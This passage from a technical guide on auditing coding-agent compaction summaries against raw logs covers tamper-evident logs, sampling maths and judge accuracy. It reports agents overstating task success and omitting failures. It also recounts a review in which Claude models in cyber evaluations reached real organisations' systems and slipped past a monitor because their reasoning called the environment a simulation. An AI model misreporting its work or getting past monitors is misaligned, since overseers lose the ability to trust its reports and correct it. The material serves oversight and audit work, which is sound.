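| Also clearing old tool output | Near baseline | Near baseline | Near baseline |
| Also saving the full history to a file | Near baseline | Near baseline | About 0.24 |
| Removing the model's older reasoning first | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | Near baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

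No method clearly beat the baseline on any of the three benchmarks. The full copy on disk didn't help, even though each summary gave its location. Using the smaller summariser, Haiku, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 16 points and GPT-5.3-Codex's by 20, but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6's, possibly because Haiku and Opus both come from Anthropic. An operator therefore can't assume that a method that works with one model will work with another.

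The individual figures are rough because the researchers used only three PaperBench papers and planned two runs for each paper and setting. On ProgramBench, the choice of method did not significantly affect any model's score.

The method may still matter, because ProgramBench scores don't fall when a summary drops the ban on internet access, and an agent that breaks the ban may even score higher. Salle and colleagues' main results give rule loss by model and by number of compactions, not by method, so the comparison doesn't show which method keeps the most rules.

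Scores also don't reflect what the user or an investigator needs to know, such as why the tables are empty.

An operator can still use task scores to reject a rule that makes the agent perform worse. The operator should then choose among the remaining rules based on how many constraints, failures and unverified results each one preserves.

### Revising the rule

The first version of a compaction policy will be wrong in places. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends letting observed failures determine what compaction preserves. When a reviewer traces a failed task to missing context, the failure report should give the policy version and identify the log entries that should have been kept. The operator then changes the policy and runs the same task several times under both the old and new versions, because results vary from run to run.

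In the guide's example, an agent mistakenly recommends removing wrapper code, and the reviewer identifies missing context as the first cause. The repeated runs test whether the agent now leaves the wrapper in place and uses the evidence that the new policy retains. The guide bases its case for tuning compaction on one strong study by Kang and colleagues. That study included no coding tasks, so the benefit for coding agents is an inference.

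Learning from failures works best for information the agent needs to finish its task, because the task fails when that information is missing. If a summary drops a ban that covers a folder, there may be no visible problem for months, until the agent reaches that folder. A missing record of a violation may never cause a task to fail. The operator should therefore include the rows for constraints, permissions, irreversible actions and violations from the start.

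## Auditing summaries against the raw log

An operator can tell whether summaries follow a retention rule only by comparing them with the raw log. An audit extends the short check for failures and unverified results to the whole summary, and adds a secure log, grading and corrections. The same procedure works for final reports, which have been studied far more than compaction summaries.

### The procedure

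1. Secure the log. The scaffold has to write it and store it where the agent can't change it. Save the summary beside it and note which entries the summary replaced.
2. Split the summary into claims. Each should be a single statement that the log could confirm or refute.
3. Match each claim to the log entries that support it. Note the entry numbers, and mark the claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or impossible to settle from the log.
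4. Go from the log to the summary. List failures, irreversible actions, broken rules, new prohibitions, withdrawn permissions and steps that never ran, and look for each one in the summary.
5. Grade every error by what could happen if nobody corrects it.
6. Append corrections, and leave the original summary as it is.

The table applies steps 3 and 4 to the first summary of the invoice session.

| Item | Raw log | Finding |
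|---|---|---|
| "corrected it in export.py" | Edit to export.py, log 279 | Supported |
| "tests pass" | 14 export tests passed, log 298; no entry for the other 216 | Unsupported for the full suite |
| Ban on changes in the billing folder | User's message, log 212 | Missing from the summary |
| Failed database reset | Permission error, log 251 | Missing from the summary |

An auditor who checked only the statements in this summary would have found one vague phrase and missed both the ban and the damaged database.

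In step 3, a claim about an action needs a log entry for that action. A claim about an outcome needs an entry for the check that confirmed it, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) argue in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. In one session they examined, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. In another, an agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), but the log showed that it had only inspected an earlier test run.

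In step 4, the auditor can search for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions, instead of reading every entry closely. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich ran such a search on 355,942 tool calls, only 0.3 percent matched, or about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to read. The search would not find an email sent to the wrong customer, though, so the auditor has to adapt the patterns to the agent's tools.

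Grading by consequence tells the operator how soon to correct an error:

| Correct the error | If it could lead to | Invoice session |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's next action | A broken rule or irreversible harm | The missing ban, because the next step leads into the billing folder |
| Before related work resumes | Wrong or wasted work | The missing record of the failed reset |
| Before anyone relies on the report | A person's wrong decision | "tests pass" |
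| At any time | Nothing of importance | A wrong count of files read |

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) likewise recommends matching the depth of checking to the decision at stake. One agent in the study miscounted some files, but its comparison of two folders was still usable. Another reported that a fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Someone relying on that report could have released software without the fix.

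They also recommend that a correction name the claim it revises, keep the part that was true, and state what remains to be done and which record would confirm it. For the invoice session, it could read:

> This correction to summary 1 was added at 16:40. "Tests pass" covers only the 14 export tests (log 298); the other 216 have not run. The summary also omits that the user's ban on changes in the billing folder still applies (log 212), and that reset_db.sh failed, leaving the customers and credit_notes tables empty (log 251). Confirming a repair requires checking that both tables contain rows, then running all 230 tests.

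When an audit corrects a summary, the original text has to stay because the agent acted on it. If someone replaced "tests pass" with the correct number, an investigator could no longer tell why the agent skipped the other tests. The scaffold should also pin the correction so that the next compaction can't remove it.

### Securing the log

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a log that reveals later changes. Each record includes a hash of the previous record, which is a short code computed from the record's text that changes whenever the text does. Anyone who alters or deletes a record therefore breaks the chain at that point. At every compaction, the scaffold also saves the location and hash of the full transcript, along with a list of the constraints and identifiers that the summary kept or dropped. An auditor can then tell exactly which history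 a summary replaced.

These records averaged 524 bytes in the researchers' test, so a thousand of them take up about half a megabyte, not counting the transcripts. Writing the record for a compaction typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Checking whether a summary has kept a constraint in different words takes longer because it requires a model call.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that the scaffold never recorded, such as an action taken through an unmonitored channel. It also doesn't protect against an operator who rewrites the whole store, a case that Shah and Kathrotia exclude. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator would need an independent copy of the latest hash. Shah and Kathrotia cite one system that can publish such hashes on a public ledger.

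A log of tool calls isn't enough to audit compaction, because a ban can disappear from the context without any tool call. In 240 artificial runs, half of them with planted faults, the tool-call log revealed 16.7 percent of the faults, compared with 98.3 percent for the full set of records. The researchers planted the faults at the points their own design records, so the comparison favours that design. Even so, the operator needs to save every summary and the input that the agent received after each compaction.

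The auditor's notes should let someone else repeat the check. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) recommends that each reference to evidence include the quoted words, their position, a hash and the version of the source. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests testing the whole system by checking whether a program can list the unsupported claims in a final report and trace any number in it back to its source.

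### How much of the log a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich carried out a comparison of this kind on 5,851 real coding sessions. They used the whole of SWE-chat, the collection from which Salle and colleagues took their 44 sessions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each agent's final message into claims. A program matched claims that named a file or command to the log, and the model handled most of the rest. The researchers then calculated the share of actions that no claim referred to:

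omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions in the log)

Mean omission was 0.906 over the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven.

The omission rate depends heavily on report length, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so at least 55 actions must remain unmatched and the omission rate can't be lower than 55/59, or 0.93. The actual median was 0.949, or three matched actions out of 59. A typical report therefore came within about one action of the best score its length allowed. The mean is lower because some sessions had short logs.

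The measure also treats all actions alike. An accurate claim that the agent read 40 files counts as one action. A four-claim report scores the same whether it mentions the failed database reset or a directory listing. An operator who sets a target for this score will get longer reports that may still omit the serious events. The share of serious events that a report retains is a better target.

The researchers also gave Haiku only the final report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading or writing. They compared the list with the log using an F1 score, which here equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists. The mean score was 0.202 and the median was 0.143. The researchers describe the mean as recovering about a fifth of the log.

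Length limits this score too. If the model correctly lists four actions from a log of 59, it scores 8/63, or 0.13, which is close to the median. The score also covers only six broad types of action, such as running a command, and doesn't reflect which command the agent ran or whether it worked.

According to the paper's abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. But in the results, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (95 percent confidence interval, 0.6 to 2.5 points). The abstract's claim is therefore wrong for omission. The difference is small, but a sample of 4,796 sessions is large enough to detect it. The results don't compare the F1 score with later correction, only with how far the agent departed from its plan.

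The thinness of a report therefore gives an auditor almost no help in finding the sessions that went wrong.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

Agents often state a plan before they act, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the final report resembles that plan more than it resembles the work. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types. LCS (longest common subsequence) is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

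divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. Instead, it reads two files, edits one and reads another. The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 1/3. The agent then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

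Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports were closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, but closer to the abandoned plan when agents departed from it most. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the length of all three sequences.

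Both formulas use the log, which may explain part of this link. A log with few types of action will fit both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both scores. Repair also measures the order of action types, so a high value doesn't show that any statement is false.

Agents skipped 28 percent of their planned steps on average, so an auditor can list the planned steps that have no entry in the log and check whether the agent reported any of them as done. In the invoice session, this check would quickly reveal a plan to run all 230 tests.

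### A judge that accepted most unsupported claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had Haiku judge whether the log supported the claims that the program couldn't match. They then tested the model's verdicts by hand on 99 claims:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader found unsupported. Its mistakes mostly favoured the agent, so a low error rate from this judge would have been falsely reassuring. The researchers reported the failed test and drew no conclusions from the model's overall estimate that 35.3 percent of claims lacked support. The findings on omission are less affected, because a lenient judge can only make reports look more complete than they are.

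An operator should run the same test before relying on any automated judge. Someone labels a sample of claims by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the operator then counts how many of the unsupported claims the judge caught. Overall agreement with the hand labels is a poor substitute for this count. If 98 percent of the claims are supported, a judge that approves every claim will agree with the labels 98 percent of the time without catching any unsupported claims.

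*AgentLTL* (2026) compared a language model with a rule-based check on whether an agent's answers had support. The two agreed on 77.6 percent of 1,917 records, but the model marked only 6.4 percent of answers as supported and the rules 20.9 percent, so they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

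A model judge's reliability also depends on the task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports about 94 percent agreement between GPT-5.5 and human annotators, with a kappa of 0.93, when they labelled the purpose of agents' actions and the stage at which a task failed. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), models agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read a file. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action across a long log. This is a good reason to split a summary into claims and have the judge check them one at a time.

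When a program can check a claim, it is often more reliable than a language model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, compared with 95 for a language model. The programs could inspect the application's state directly, while the model had to infer it from screenshots. In an audit, a program can look up exit codes, test counts and file changes, and the model can compare wording.

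### Unfaithful claims in work reports

Yang and colleagues also used sessions from SWE-chat. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond the evidence in the agent's own records. To study such claims, they collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 claims into four categories with eleven subtypes.

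| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had pushed its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line showing only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version reported as healthy, based on a health check of the old one |

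The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because some claims belong to several categories. They cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so errors that are hard to notice may be underrepresented.

Most of these agents had done real work. In the "Done" case, 225 tests had passed and the agent had pushed its changes, but not to the place the user had asked for. An auditor who only confirmed that the tests ran would approve that report, so the evidence has to concern the right file, version and destination.

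The researchers annotated a separate random sample of 435 reports to estimate how common the problem is, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37 percent). One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than having two people label them independently.

They then built FaithDetector, a tool based on GPT-6 Astra that uses the categories to check each claim in a report against the preceding log. They compared it with the same model given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

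| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Recall matters more for an audit, and even FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight.

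The judge in the larger study caught only 26 of 63 unsupported claims. FaithDetector did much better, but it uses a much stronger model and received more detailed instructions. The earlier judge also saw only the claims that a program couldn't match, which are probably harder to judge. The two results don't show how much each difference contributed, and neither comes from compaction summaries.

FaithDetector also checks only the claims a report makes. It can't catch a failed reset that the agent never mentions, so an audit still has to search the log for events missing from the summary.

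### How many summaries to check

An operator who can't audit every summary can check a random sample. If a share p of all summaries hide a serious event, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 percent of summaries hide a serious event, 150 checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one. If the checks find none, the true share could still be about 2 percent.

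Both statements assume that a check never misses a hidden event. If it catches only a share s of these events, p in the formula becomes p × s. The table uses the recall of FaithDetector and of the lenient judge as example values of s, although both were measured on unsupported claims, not hidden events.

| Hidden events the check catches | Chance of finding one in 150 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
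|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 149 |
| 87% | 93% | 171 |
| 41% | 71% | 362 |

The formula is also valid only if errors are independent, but later summaries in a session can inherit mistakes from earlier ones. The auditor should therefore choose sessions at random and check one summary from each.

Random sampling works poorly for very rare events. If one summary in a thousand hides something serious, an auditor has to check about 3,000 summaries to have a 95 percent chance of finding a case.

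### What Anthropic's transcript review found and missed

A stored log can still reveal a lot months later, as a review of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests shows. In these tests, Claude models had to break into fictional companies in what they were told was a simulation without internet access. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the real internet.

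Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. A configuration mistake had given the test machines internet access, and the models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

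The three incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500. A random sample of 150 runs would have had a 0.6 percent chance of including any of the six, so only a targeted search could realistically have found them.

But Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. One contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An audit should therefore begin with an independent list of all sessions, such as billing records, and account for any that are missing from the search.

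Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Finding known cases is a useful minimum test of a search, but it doesn't show how many unknown cases the search would miss, especially those without the signs used to select transcripts.

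Anthropic also used the logs to correct its own account. In July, it wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It had since shown the tool results from one incident to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, each result without the rest of the history. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning at only about 1 percent of its actions.

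Anthropic restarted the model at many points in the same transcript, which contained two compactions, and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly before the first compaction, the model acknowledged that they might in roughly 5 to 25 percent of answers. After that compaction, the share fell to nearly zero and stayed there while the model published a malicious software package. After the second, it rose to about 40 percent. These results come from a single transcript, but an auditor can use the same method to test whether a summary has changed an agent's view of its situation.

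The review also shows how an agent's own explanations can mislead a judge. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in this incident, because the model's reasoning described the environment as a simulation. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only messages, tool calls and results. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model's reasoning had not described it. An auditor should therefore have the judge check the actions and results alone first, then again with the agent's explanations.

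### The case for and against routine auditing

The most obvious objection to auditing is the time it takes. If a careful audit takes 20 minutes, 150 audits take 50 hours. Many of the errors will also be harmless. In the SWE-chat sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, half of the lost constraints never became relevant again.

Auditing against the raw log also raises a privacy problem. The log may contain passwords, customer data and everything the user wrote, so auditing an agent also means reading people's messages. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes logging hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the content. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a text hasn't changed, but can't learn from it whether a test failed. As a compromise, Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, for fixed identifiers, and keeping the full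 text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The auditor can then open only the entries needed for a particular check.

People are also bad at checking long logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which participants found basic logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy. *AgentLens* (2026) describes grading long coding sessions by hand as exhausting and error-prone. In its informal tests, a language model agreed with the human graders at least as well as the graders agreed with one another. This is some evidence for using models as graders, and also a reason to be careful about treating human labels as the truth.

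Automated judges raise false alarms as well as missing errors. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of faithful claims. At that rate, about 36 percent of accurate summaries with 20 claims each would receive at least one false alarm, assuming the mistakes are independent. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop taking flags seriously.

The main argument for auditing is that later steps cannot be relied on to catch an error in a summary, because the agent, its later sessions and the user all depend on that summary. In the cases that Yang and colleagues collected, the error was found only because a user challenged a specific claim, and users cannot challenge a claim about an event they have never heard of. Some scaffolds also delete their logs after a few weeks, and a summary cannot be audited against its log once the log is gone.

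After a user challenged an unfaithful claim, dealing with it took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, and any damage done before they noticed the problem.

These arguments favour routine audits for agents that can delete data, contact people or pass their notes to later sessions. They are much weaker for a short task whose result someone will fully test anyway. The objections to auditing apply mainly when people read whole logs. A program that checks whether every failed command appears in the summary uses few resources and doesn't require anyone to read the user's messages.

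### Choosing what to audit

An operator can audit every summary, a random sample, or those from sessions with a warning sign.

| | Every summary | Random sample | Audits triggered by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to find | Anything the check recognises | Common errors | Serious errors with a known warning sign |
| Likely to miss | Anything the check doesn't recognise | Rare errors | Errors without a warning sign |
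| Overall error rate | Yes, if the operator has tested the check | Yes, within a margin | No |
| Main cost | Computing and false alarms | People's time | Choosing and updating the triggers |

Auditing everything is realistic only with automated checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended automated monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. The missed Mythos 5 incident shows that this monitoring can still fail when a monitor accepts the agent's explanation.

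The three approaches work best together. A program can check every summary for pinned constraints, failed commands and unsupported test counts before the agent continues, while a correction can still prevent harm. Certain events should trigger a full audit, such as an irreversible command, a withdrawn permission, or a claim of success with no matching check in the log. A person should also audit a random sample of the remaining summaries to learn what the triggers miss.

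Suppose an agent produces 2,000 summaries a month and 40 of them hide a serious event. The triggers select 300 summaries, including 30 of the 40. The other 10 are among the remaining 1,700. If a person checks 150 of those 1,700 at random each month and never overlooks an event, the chance of finding at least one is about 60 percent in one month and 94 percent over three. When the sample reveals a hidden event, the operator can look for a sign in the log that would have identified it and add that sign to the triggers.
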